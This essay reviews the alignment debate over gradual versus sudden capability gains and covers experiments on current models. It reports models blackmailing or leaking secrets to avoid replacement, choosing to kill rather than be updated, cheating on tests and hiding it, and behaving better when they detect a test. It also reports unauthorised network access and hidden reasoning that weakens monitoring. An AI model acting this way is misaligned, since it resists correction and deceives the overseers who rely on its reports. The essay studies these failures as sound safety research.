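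Barak expects misaligned AIs to make mistakes early. Several companies will run many copies of their AIs, so even if each copy calculates its chances of success correctly, some are likely to get caught. A misaligned AI may also have goals other than world domination, and misbehave to achieve them. He finds it highly unlikely that AIs that still fail at other tasks would hide their intentions perfectly every time.

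Ryan Greenblatt, who broadly agreed that people will be able to study scheming AIs in advance, described a case in which studying them wouldn't be enough. Suppose AIs above a certain level can reliably hide their plans but can't take over until they reach a much higher level. Researchers can then study only the less capable schemers, but their methods have to keep working on AIs up to the higher level. If AI progresses slowly between the two levels, everything looks fine for longer.

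### The last safe test and the first dangerous use

The philosopher Will MacAskill thought the book skipped the most important period, between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. In that period, people could put vast amounts of AI labour into alignment and get a much better idea of what the first superintelligences would be like. They would start by aligning or controlling a system slightly below AGI, use it to help align AGI, and then use both to align the next system. Yudkowsky considers gradual progress of little value because the first try must succeed anyway, a view MacAskill called misguided.

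Bensinger replied that slower progress would help only as much as giving alchemists ten years instead of one to turn lead into gold. He compared a gradual takeoff to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. He also read MacAskill as more or less asking governments to sit back and let companies build superintelligence. MacAskill said he wanted governments to have the option of slowing AI down, and Bensinger added a correction to his reply. MacAskill also pointed out that Bensinger had called current alignment work insufficient rather than irrelevant. He asked how anyone could be so confident that it would still be insufficient once people had more time and help from AI.

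MacAskill's chain of systems doesn't remove the need to succeed the first time, because once AIs are powerful enough to win, every further step has to go well. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there are ten such steps. If each has a 95 percent chance of going well, the chance that all ten do is about 60 percent. At 90 percent each, it is about 35 percent, which is worse than a single leap with an even chance of success. Smaller steps therefore help only if each is much safer than a single leap would be. They might be, because each system would closely resemble the one before it, and people could still recover from mistakes made early in the chain.

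Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, clarified the term "first critical try" in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. A try is critical if failure would be unacceptable, and how much it counts as a first depends on how much it differs from earlier tries. The first rocket to reach orbit was very much a first, while an eleventh flight to the International Space Station, in a capsule identical to ten that returned safely, is hardly a first, even if the astronauts are new. Joe Carlsmith had also stressed in a 2024 essay on first critical tries that people still learn from failures that don't end in extinction.

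Under Kokotajlo's definition, a large jump in capability makes the critical try more of a first, because the AI differs more from anything people have tested. With gradual progress, the AI may have changed very little since the last safe test, but its situation has changed because it can now win. Yudkowsky compares this to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars. The person is the same in both cases, but the billion is much more tempting to steal.

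Shlegeris accepts something close to the book's conditional claim about today's methods, if the world is also like today's. But superintelligence may arrive in a very different world, where researchers have worked with powerful AI for years and often seen it do harm. He says Yudkowsky and Soares are confident these differences won't matter, but they offer almost no justification for this in their book. He adds that their arguments are much stronger for AIs far beyond human ability than for those barely past it. Gradual progress therefore has some value, because the first AI able to win would be barely capable of it.

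Christiano complained in 2022 that Yudkowsky often moved between two claims, that alignment must work on the first critical try and that people can't learn anything about it beforehand. The 2026 essay rejects the second claim. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, replied that this didn't address the real disagreement. He thinks there is some probability of irreversible catastrophe at each level of AI capability, and that preparation with weaker AIs can substantially reduce it. How much it helps depends on how long people have, how well they use the time, and how similar the weaker AIs are to the stronger ones. Greenblatt also called this a quantitative question, and found nothing in the essay that would settle it for AI. The comparison with Mars probes can't settle it either, because nobody knows whether the difference between superintelligence and the last AI people test will be larger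 or smaller than the difference between a flight to Mars and a test on Earth. Yudkowsky thinks it will obviously be far larger.

### Whether anyone would use the time

Gradual progress helps only if people use it to make AI safer. Bensinger, partly paraphrasing a colleague, guessed that humans and AIs below superhuman level would make "basically none" of the necessary alignment progress if companies raced ahead. Kokotajlo thinks that a company close to an intelligence explosion might pause for a month to test its AI, but not for a year. In several of his group's war games, mildly superhuman AIs warned their companies that they couldn't reliably align the next generation. The players acting as chief executives overruled them because a rival would otherwise get ahead. These games show what the players found believable, which is weaker evidence than a real company's response to such a warning.

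Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance of failure does not depend on a jump in capability. If people faced a single critical try with only the usual amount of over-optimism, he would give them about a two-thirds chance of success. But he expects more than one such try, and two independent tries would both succeed only four times in nine. He then lowers the odds further because researchers understand AI poorly, companies keep their work secret and, above all, they are racing. He arrives at an 80 or 90 percent chance of failure if the race continues.

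Shlegeris is more hopeful, but he says that many of the reasons for hope require every company with a dangerous model to take competent precautions, and that it is very unclear whether they will. MacAskill expects that once AI fully automates AI research, it will produce three to five years' worth of progress in one year, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance of a much larger acceleration. Even on his main forecast, people would have to fit several years of learning into one.

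Kokotajlo also expects fairly continuous progress, but he thinks it will be too fast for the warnings Barak is counting on to come in time. He told Barak that he doesn't expect an AI to scheme against its developer, get as far as seizing a data centre or winning the leadership's trust, and then get caught before another AI succeeds. If he expected this to happen repeatedly, he would think people had several chances to learn how to control AIs that powerful.

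## Whether alignment methods carry over to more capable systems

Practice on weaker AIs is useful mainly if the methods that make them behave well keep working as AI becomes more capable. Rohin Shah and Yudkowsky argued about this in November 2021, in the log *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022). Shah accepted much of the sharp-threshold view, agreeing that an AI able to change the world must plan towards goals and that such planning is dangerous if the goal is bad. But he couldn't see why the goal would almost certainly be bad.

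### Beliefs and aims

Yudkowsky thinks training corrects an AI's beliefs much more reliably than its aims. He puts this most concisely in his June 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe, in a passage that Byrnes (2025) quotes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. When an AI has a false belief, he argues, "reality hits back" at its wrong predictions, and training corrects the belief. Training doesn't correct a wrong aim in this way if the aim leads to good behaviour in training. For example, two engineers who want very different things can agree on every fact about steel and both build bridges that stand.

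He therefore expects abilities to carry over to new situations more readily than good behaviour does. Shah gave the example of training an AI to answer emails and social media posts, with users saying which replies were good. This AI would be too weak to fool the users, so they could judge it properly. Yudkowsky objected that any task that could save the world, such as designing microscopic machines, would be nothing like answering emails. He expected the AI's skill at planning to carry over to such a task, but not its "corrigibility", its willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

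Soares, who had joined the conversation, explained why an AI's capabilities might carry over to new situations when its values don't. Good ways of thinking help with every problem an AI faces, so training constantly reinforces them. The values people want it to have aren't contained in the problems, and they have no simple boundary. MIRI had also looked for, and not found, a mathematical description of a goal-directed AI that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to make them do so.

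After the debate, Yudkowsky added that an AI could be fatal even if it learned perfectly from its training. People who rate an AI's behaviour make systematic mistakes. An AI that learned exactly what produces high ratings would learn that deceiving the raters and taking control of the rating system also produce them.

### Shah's answers

Shah saw no particular reason to expect the AI in the email example to be safe on the new task, but no strong reason to expect it to be unsafe either. He pointed out that Yudkowsky would rightly reject the argument that a robot trained only on blue cars must be bad at driving red ones. Yudkowsky agreed that what is learned in training can carry over to cases unlike the training examples, since humans evolved on the savannah and learned to work in space.

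Shah also thought that human values are easier to find than Soares suggested. Many are implicit in internet text, and an AI that predicts this text well must understand them. Training might then only have to connect the AI's goals to concepts it already has. He didn't expect this to happen with GPT-3, which understood too little, but he wouldn't be shocked if it happened with an AGI.

To reduce mistaken ratings, people can have an AI help them judge. In a method called debate, two copies of an AI answer a question and argue about it, and a person rewards the one with the better answer. Each copy helps the person find faults in the other's answer. Yudkowsky doubted that an AI trained on text in this way would learn serious engineering before some other kind of AI ended the world.

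Shah complained that when he asked why an AI would have a bad goal, he was often told what a capable AI with a bad goal would do. His complaint is fair for part of the exchange. The "reality hits back" argument is not circular, but it shows only that training leaves an AI's aims less settled than its beliefs, not that those aims will be lethal. Yudkowsky expects the worst because surprises are mostly bad when people work with powerful forces. For example, engineers who are wrong about a rocket don't usually find that it works better than they expected. This comparison holds only if most of the aims an AI might acquire are dangerous, and Shah's point about human concepts is a reason to doubt that.

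Shah and Yudkowsky also differed about how much people can learn from a failure. Shah suspected that Yudkowsky was confident because he thought experiments on controllable AIs reveal almost nothing about a superintelligence. Yudkowsky said that people do learn something from early failures. The researchers who hoped to make great progress on AI in one summer at Dartmouth College in the 1950s learned that the problem was harder than they had thought, but not how to build AGI the following year.

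### The sharp left turn

*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022) illustrates this disagreement with a fictional company, OpenMind, that trains AIs in many video games and simulations. The AIs readily pursue goals that the staff describe in English. To teach them to accept being shut down, the company trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game. They also learn not to strip the landscape bare in Minecraft, and they answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. The staff conclude that alignment was easy.

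In Soares's scenario, the abilities of one AI then start to generalise much more widely. It masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world, probably without specific training for its greatest feats. Soares calls this change the "sharp left turn". The AI's good behaviour doesn't generalise with its abilities. It now understands that it can't achieve its goals if people shut it down, so it tries to avoid shutdown, deceiving them if that helps.

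Soares explains the difference by comparing capability to a well that AIs slide into. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and get things done, so they push an AI in the same direction. But an AI can think well in the service of almost any goal, and no similar well pulls its goals towards what people want. Becoming more capable can also undo earlier safety training. For example, a habit of accepting shutdown then conflicts with the AI's understanding that it needs to keep running.

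The sharp left turn doesn't require AI to improve itself. Soares notes that humans left the other animals far behind without being able to redesign their own brains. His claim that the turn will be sharp is separate from his claim that alignment will fail to keep up. Abilities might generalise widely over several years, and good behaviour might still fail to follow. A gradualist who shows that the turn won't be sharp therefore still has to show that alignment will keep up.

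Soares said in advance that good answers to moral questions would not reassure him. He might change his mind if people came to understand intelligence much better, or if AIs passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn. He couldn't specify those levels but hoped to recognise them.

### What present language models lack

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, thinks that at the sharp left turn, AI becomes able to keep learning on its own by generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them without limit. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. AlphaZero could do something similar in chess because the rules determine who wins, and a proof checker can provide the same kind of feedback in mathematics. But people can also make progress without a perfect check,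 because they can judge whether an idea makes sense.

This kind of learning works in any orderly world, so abilities carry over. But it also gives the learner options it never had in training. Byrnes imagines a demigod called Ev who designed humans 100,000 years ago to pass on their genes. She gave them a taste for sugar and an urge to explore, tested them in Africa, and left. When she returns today, people still have these drives, but they act on them in ways she could hardly have predicted, such as playing video games. Byrnes thinks this is a better comparison than natural selection, because Ev designs a learning system and its rewards, as AI developers do.

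Some researchers claim that alignment carries over further than capability, because it is usually easier to know what you want than how to get it. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. If an AI can learn people's preferences about things nobody can do yet, it could have good aims about those things before it is able to do them.

The two claims partly concern different kinds of AI. When people take part in each discovery, they can say what they want in light of it. An AI that makes a long series of discoveries alone has to keep its aims through repeated changes in what it understands and can do. Byrnes leans towards pessimism about the second case, but he thinks it is an open question whether such an AI would keep a good motivation, and that the answer may depend on how developers train it.

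In early 2025 he judged that no publicly available model had made the turn to any significant degree. Language models could tell whether an idea was plausible, but when a session ended they lost whatever they had worked out, unless their developers trained it into them. If that is right, the good behaviour of those models supports the optimistic claim about AI that people closely supervise, but is weak evidence about AI that learns on its own.

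When Byrnes wrote, AI had not yet proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own, though he joked that this might already have changed. In 2026 AI solved or helped to solve many such problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. That doesn't settle whether newer models have made the turn, because a proof checker can supply the judgement in mathematics. METR's finding that models still do worse at tasks needing judgement fits his account. He also expects the turn to be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps taking a couple of years, so it might look continuous on every chart.

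### The case for small steps

The most direct gradualist reply came from Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher who considers the alignment of current models basically solved. His argument, made in a comment on an essay by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, works like a proof by induction. Suppose one model is aligned. As in MacAskill's chain of systems, it can help people align the next model, which is only slightly smarter. The new model starts training knowing nothing, so it is less capable than the old one for most of its training. People and the old model can use this period to instil good values, and then keep them in place as the new model overtakes the old. The new model then helps align its own successor.

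Garriga-Alonso thinks the world can survive failures along the way, because he doesn't expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage over it. Building a new model takes a lot of capital, and progress has been very smooth. Developers also have several ways to catch a bad model. They can have older models read its written reasoning, and they can use "probes" to look for signs of deception in its internal activity. A deceptive model would have to evade all of these checks at once.

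A comparison in Christiano's June 2022 reply to Yudkowsky supports this argument. He suggested that AI training is more like breeding animals than like natural selection. He thought that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely be so across the whole present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly humans carefully ran the breeding at every stage, he thought it might keep working until far beyond present human abilities. The comparison addresses the weakness in the story of Ev, who tested her humans once and then left them alone for 100,000 years, whereas AI developers can keep selecting for good behaviour at each step.

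### What the companies assume

OpenAI has planned for years to use one AI to align the next. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set the goal of building an AI aligned well enough to help solve all the other alignment problems. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI explained that it used to expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, when AI went from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

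OpenAI says these two pictures lead to opposite policies. If AGI arrives abruptly, all a company can do is practise for that moment by treating today's systems more cautiously than their power seems to warrant. OpenAI initially held back GPT-2, a 2019 language model, for this reason. If progress is continuous, a company makes the next system safe by learning from the current one, so releasing the current one helps. OpenAI compares the release of ChatGPT to a Rorschach test, because people who expected a discontinuity thought it made AGI more dangerous, while those who expected continuity saw a chance to learn.

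*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, an April 2025 Google DeepMind paper with Shah as first author, relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that gradual increases in computing power and research effort won't produce large jumps in general capability. This allows the company to test its methods as capability grows and find the flaws in time. The paper accepts that if AI went in one step from today's chatbots to a system that could replace all human work, DeepMind would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

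DeepMind's assumption doesn't limit how fast AI can improve in calendar time. If AI does much of the research, research effort could grow very quickly, and each round of testing would have to cover a larger change or take less time. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives one researcher's opinion, makes a similar objection to OpenAI's statement, arguing that "continuous" means that progress follows the earlier trend, and that a trend can predict chaos. OpenAI itself expected the change from today's world to the world after AGI to be larger than the change since the 1500s, and to start within a few years. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thought the company's assumption of continuity was far too strong and that AI had already gone through several discontinuities.

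OpenAI, which had adopted the gradualist policy, had cautioned that lessons from earlier models and training methods are useful but not definitive. In September 2026, its chief scientist gave this caveat much more weight and raised the same concern Soares had described. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment, because smarter AIs find themselves in situations less and less like their training. He expects capability jumps in the next few years at least as large as the recent ones, and warns that progress on alignment that generalises may not sufficiently outpace progress in intelligence.

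### Hubinger's hard part

Hubinger agrees with Garriga-Alonso that most current models are pretty well aligned. But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), he argues that developers haven't yet encountered the reasons why alignment might be hard. One is that an AI smarter than its overseers is hard to oversee. People can still read what a model did and see what was wrong with it. The blog post *Alignment is not solved* says that once they can't, improving a model would feel like raising its score on a test that they can't look at and don't fully trust.

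Another difficulty is making sure that models behave well for the right reasons, so that they also behave well when nobody can check. So far, developers have met only an easy form of this problem, because misaligned models reveal their bad intentions. They write them into their reasoning, for example, or misbehave openly when researchers invent a tempting situation.

Hubinger is most worried about training AI on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. Such training rewards a model for gathering money and influence, and may produce an AI with long-term goals of its own. That AI would have a reason to behave well during training, because otherwise its developers would change its goals. Once it behaves well, training that rewards only results no longer tends to correct those goals, however bad they are. In early 2024, Hubinger gave this a 20 to 25 percent chance of becoming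 a catastrophic problem. Nearly two years later, he still found it the most concerning possibility, because developers had done little training of this kind.

In 2024 he gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that learning to predict text would be enough to produce a catastrophically misaligned AI. By late 2025, after developers had trained much larger models without this happening, he had lowered his estimate to between 1 and 5 percent. So he counts the good behaviour of current models as evidence, but only against dangers those models could have revealed.

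### What has to survive each step

Garriga-Alonso's induction works only if every model can check its successor. Hubinger replied that this will get harder because capability grows exponentially, so the gap between successive models widens. A commenter who had worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index answered that whether the gap widens depends on the scale used to measure capability. The index has risen roughly linearly. METR's time horizon grows exponentially, but even that could reflect a constant gap. Suppose a two-hour task splits into two one-hour parts, and a model completes each part half the time. It then completes the whole task a quarter of the time, while a successor with twice the horizon completes it half the time. The same comparison holds at every doubling.

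Hubinger doubted that the job of overseeing a smarter AI can always be split up like this. To settle the matter, developers would need to measure how often each model finds serious faults in its successor and whether that rate falls over generations, since a general measure of capability won't settle it.

Even if the gaps stay small, they can add up. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each model's aims differ from its predecessor's by two units.

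| | After 1 model | After 10 models | After 50 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change goes in the same direction | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| Each change goes at random one way or the other (typical distance) | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| Same direction, but people remove half the total error each time | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In all three cases, each model closely resembles the one before. The total change depends on whether the individual changes go in the same direction and whether anybody corrects them against a fixed standard. Yudkowsky's point about ratings is a reason to expect them to go in the same direction, since the raters' mistakes are systematic. Garriga-Alonso is relying on something like the last row. But if only the previous model evaluates each new one, the standard changes along with the models, and the error can keep growing even though each model looks fine compared with the one before. People could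 provide a fixed standard, but only while they can understand what the models are doing.

It is also not enough for good behaviour to carry forward, because the same behaviour can have different causes. In the 2021 debate, Soares gave three reasons why a young, weak AI might accept correction. It might be corrigible, it might have good goals and accept correction only while that serves them, or it might have bad goals and calculate that resisting would get it shut down. The AI behaves the same in all three cases while it is weak, but the third becomes dangerous once it no longer expects resistance to get it shut down. The induction therefore has to start from a model that accepts correction for a reason that will still hold when it is strong, and later training has to preserve that reason. Instilling values early in training doesn't guarantee this, because Soares's argument is that such values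 fail as capability grows.

A model can also change before the next generation replaces it. Byrnes points out that human abilities grew enormously over 100,000 years in which human brains hardly changed. If a future AI learns as it works, it may become quite different from the system its developers tested. Garriga-Alonso seems to recognise this, since he hopes for models that stay good while they direct their own learning and that can align their successors.

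Hubinger worries most that a chain of similar models could pass on bad aims as faithfully as good ones. If developers use a misaligned model to design its successor, a model that can't take over the world itself could align the successor to itself and leave the takeover to a more capable descendant. Garriga-Alonso answered that people would have plenty of time to examine such a model's work with the previous model's help, and that he expects its written reasoning or a probe to reveal sabotage. Hubinger thinks a model could ruin an experiment by flipping a sign, which takes hardly any reasoning. Pachocki says OpenAI's tests show that it can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning, partly because the models are getting better at controlling that reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. At least one of Garriga-Alonso's checks is therefore getting weaker as models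 become more capable.

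## What experiments on current models add

Researchers can't yet experiment on an AI that is able to defeat its developers. But they can study a smaller version of the problem by training a model to behave well in some situations and testing it in others. How much they learn depends on how different the other situations are. *Broadening the training set for alignment* gives the example of a network that learns to recognise forks. A familiar fork seen from a new angle is an easy test, and a new fork of similar design is slightly harder. A two-pronged wooden fork, seen from below through a glass table, is much further from anything in the training data. Most tests of AI behaviour are like the new fork of similar design. Hoping that a chatbot's training will still work in an AI that runs the world is more like hoping the network will recognise the wooden fork.

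### Teaching reasons as well as answers

In 2025, Anthropic put models from several developers into fictional situations where misconduct was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Models from every developer misbehaved in at least some cases, for example by blackmailing an official or leaking secrets to a competitor, and they often disobeyed direct orders not to do these things. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of Claude.

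The experiments mostly used two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both had finished their initial training on text before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so neither could have learned about it from that training. The main measure was how often a model misbehaved in three scenarios, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

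Sonnet 4 improved surprisingly little after training on thousands of invented dilemmas, much like the test, in which the AI always resisted temptation. Training worked far better when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons. In the most efficient data, a user rather than the AI faced the dilemma, and the AI gave thoughtful advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

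| Extra training for Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (millions of tokens, or word fragments) | Misconduct in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, AI resists | 30 | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, AI resists and gives ethical reasons | about 30 | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 | about 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had revised each example answer to fit the constitution, and without these revisions, the misconduct rate was 19 percent.

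Training on test-like dilemmas also didn't reduce misconduct in separate, broader audits, where the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic had trained only two of its released models on such dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which came out later.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because the safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, so when Claude had to act on its own with software tools, it relied on what it had learned from internet text. They suspect it took the scenario for the beginning of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in science fiction would. Sonnet 4 did misbehave more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers then trained a model on documents about the constitution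 and stories of AIs behaving well, none written with the blackmail test in mind. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 percent to 19 percent.

A gradualist can see this as ordinary engineering. Anthropic found a failure while it was harmless, worked out a likely cause, and developed a remedy that also worked in situations unlike the training. Someone on Yudkowsky's side will notice that training on test-like dilemmas can produce an excellent score while leaving much of the problem in place. Anthropic discovered this because it could run other tests without a failure being catastrophic.

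The benefit of the documents also lasted through further reinforcement learning. But the researchers chose training tasks that reward harmless behaviour, which should reduce misconduct even without the documents. Hubinger worries most about training that rewards only results, which would be a harder test of whether the benefit lasts. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

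### Lessons that spread too little or too far

Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which the simplest training also generalised poorly. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training can carry over from giving advice to acting alone, while Lindsey was describing what usually happens. He offers a general judgement and no measured rate, but his team investigates how the company's models go wrong.

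OpenAI got a negative result from a method similar to Anthropic's document training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents that portray AI as aligned or misaligned, before the training that teaches it to reason. The misaligned documents made the model behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. In more realistic tests of chat and independent action, the choice of documents made no substantial difference.

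The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so it isn't clear why their results differ. One possibility is that Anthropic's documents gave a detailed picture of Claude itself, which later training could reinforce. Another is that harmlessness training preserves what the documents taught, while reasoning training removes it. The second explanation would be worse for safety, because companies are expanding reasoning training to make models better at hard tasks.

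Training on a narrow task can also change a model's behavior much more broadly than anyone intended. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to programming about 20 percent of the time, saying for example that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. When the researchers kept the same code but changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the trained model no longer gave misaligned answers to these questions.

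This experiment supports both sides. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would write such code, and generalised from that. If training on bad behaviour in one area can make a model worse everywhere, training on good behaviour with good reasons might make it better everywhere, which is roughly what happened when Sonnet 4 was trained on advice. That fits Shah's suggestion that training might only need to connect an AI's goals to concepts it already has. However, the result surprised the people who found it. Developers who can't predict whether a lesson will stay narrow or change a model's whole character lack the kind of understanding that Yudkowsky thinks a critical try requires.

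### The same remedy on a larger model

Most of these studies test one model in new situations. The dispute over takeoff is more about whether a method that works on one model will work on a more capable one, and few experiments measure this directly. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) comes closest. In that study, AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to make a model break its rules). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, and trained a target model for about half an hour to try to improve its scores on public safety tests without making it much less capable.

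The agents' best methods significantly reduced the failures. They also worked on a test that the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times the size of the target. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to work on the same tests, and the agents' best methods beat theirs.

A 4.7-fold increase is modest compared with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which multiplied the number of parameters by more than a hundred, or about three 4.7-fold increases in a row. A gradualist can say that developers should take smaller steps and repeat the check after each one. But the experiment tested a method on larger models whose behaviour people could still judge, so it can't show what happens once people are unable to judge it. Anthropic also notes that nobody tested whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other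 tasks, the same gap as in the work on blackmail.

The study gives some support to MacAskill's hope that AI labour will speed up alignment research. That support covers failures that researchers can already measure, where an agent can try something and see whether its score improves. An agent helping to align a smarter successor would also have to find failures that nobody has a test for.

Agentic misconduct in Anthropic's own models shows no simple trend with capability. Claude Opus 4 was more prone to it than the smaller Sonnet 4, which by itself suggests that the problem grows with size. But Opus 4.5, released after Anthropic changed its training, scored zero on the same kind of test. Kutasov and colleagues applied their techniques to every model from Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements, but they say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

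### When a model recognises the test

A good score means less if a model can tell it is being tested. According to OpenAI's system card of November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than earlier models did, and other companies' models often recognise them too.

In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test. According to figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, it resorted to blackmail 55 percent of the time when it concluded that the scenario was real and 6.5 percent when it concluded that it wasn't. If a model with those rates takes half of its tests to be real, its measured blackmail rate is about 31 percent. If a newer model with the same rates takes only a tenth of its tests to be real, the measured rate falls by almost two-thirds, to about 11 percent, even though the newer model would blackmail just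 as often when it thought the situation was real.

Something like this may have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind recalled that the model had scored 0 percent on Anthropic's misalignment tests, as if the company had "magically solved alignment", but that it had simply become much better at noticing tests. Kutasov and colleagues' account of the same model suggests a possible cause. Training on thousands of artificial dilemmas can teach a model to recognize them as well as how to behave in them.

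Reading what a model writes doesn't always reveal whether it has recognised a test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one AI to describe another's internal activity in words and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Using this method, they found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. Such methods might eventually let developers correct for the problem, though Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing down its reasoning.

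A model may behave better in tests without plotting to, because its training rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests. Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, if it takes the scenario for fiction and plays the villain. In either case, developers learn how the model behaves in situations it finds artificial, but both sides want to know how it behaves when it thinks the stakes are real.

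*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reviews three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's computers. The models were taking a cybersecurity test without their usual safeguards, and a setup mistake had left them connected to the internet. In separate testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic blamed poor security and two faults in the models, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier system cards. Earlier testing had therefore given a correct warning, as gradualists hope it will, but Anthropic hadn't fixed the problem before it caused harm outside the laboratory.

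### Alien drives or human failings

In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast two kinds of AI. One deeply wants to help. The other has strange drives that happen to make it helpful under ordinary conditions, but it would like other conditions even more. Both act helpfully most of the time, so Yudkowsky and Soares look at unusual cases. They list six kinds of misconduct:

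- An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed, forged legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- Nine of ten models in an Anthropic test were willing, in a hypothetical scenario, to kill a person rather than undergo an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks. One user said that it apologised when caught and then cheated again where this was harder to spot.
- xAI's Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
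- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots fed some users' delusions, with psychosis and suicide among the results.

Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list is distinctly human, including the Hitler example, since Hitler was a person. They add that such behaviour is rare and point again to how controllable language models had become by GPT-5.

Neither side wrote down its predictions before these incidents, but one can work out roughly what each theory should have led people to expect.

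| Observation | If the drives are alien | If the failings are human |
|---|---|---|
| Models help most users most of the time | Expected | Expected |
| Models misbehave in unusual situations | Expected, in no particular form | Expected, in forms familiar from human writing |
| Models condemn a behaviour and then engage in it | Expected | Expected, since people do this too |
| Stories about well-behaved AIs reduce blackmail | No clear prediction | Expected |
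| Training against one fault leaves others in place | Expected | No clear prediction |

Most of the list therefore does little to distinguish the theories. The rarity of misconduct doesn't either, because Yudkowsky and Soares also expect models to behave well in ordinary conversations. Growing controllability is compatible with their view too, since they think developers can train models to be pleasant on the surface. But when a theory predicts strange behaviour without specifying the kind, seeing a particular kind supports it only a little. Barnett and colleagues complain, with some justification, that Yudkowsky and Soares never predicted that AI with today's command of language would be so easy to make friendly.

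The two sides sometimes cite the same kind of behaviour as evidence for opposite views. Yudkowsky and Soares think it bizarre that a chatbot claimed to have taken a holiday with an ex-wife. Anthropic counts a similar remark, Claude's promise to deliver snacks in a navy blazer and red tie, as a sign of how human-like its models are. Anthropic argues that human-like behaviour appears to be the default, rather than mainly the result of deliberate training. A system that has learned to continue human writing will tend to continue it as a human character would. This explains why the remarks sound human but leaves open what produces them, since, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, a language model can play a sea captain without becoming one.

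Yudkowsky and Soares's best evidence is the harm to delusional users. When asked how to treat a person with psychosis, ChatGPT gives sensible advice and can explain why encouraging the delusion would be wrong. Hours into a conversation with such a person, it has sometimes encouraged the delusion anyway. Shah had hoped that an AI's understanding of human values would make it easier to give the AI good aims. This case shows that an AI can have that understanding and still not act on it, though they accept that the model may just lose track of what it knows in a long conversation.

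Barnett and colleagues also discount odd behaviour provoked by jailbreaks, because they see no reason to think a superintelligence will face inputs chosen to trip it up. In a line-by-line reply on the forum LessWrong, S.K. answers that Grok's antisemitism arose without a jailbreak. It apparently followed from an xAI instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. S.K. adds that even if AIs had human drives, making them safe might be as hard as stopping ordinary Germans from supporting the Nazis.

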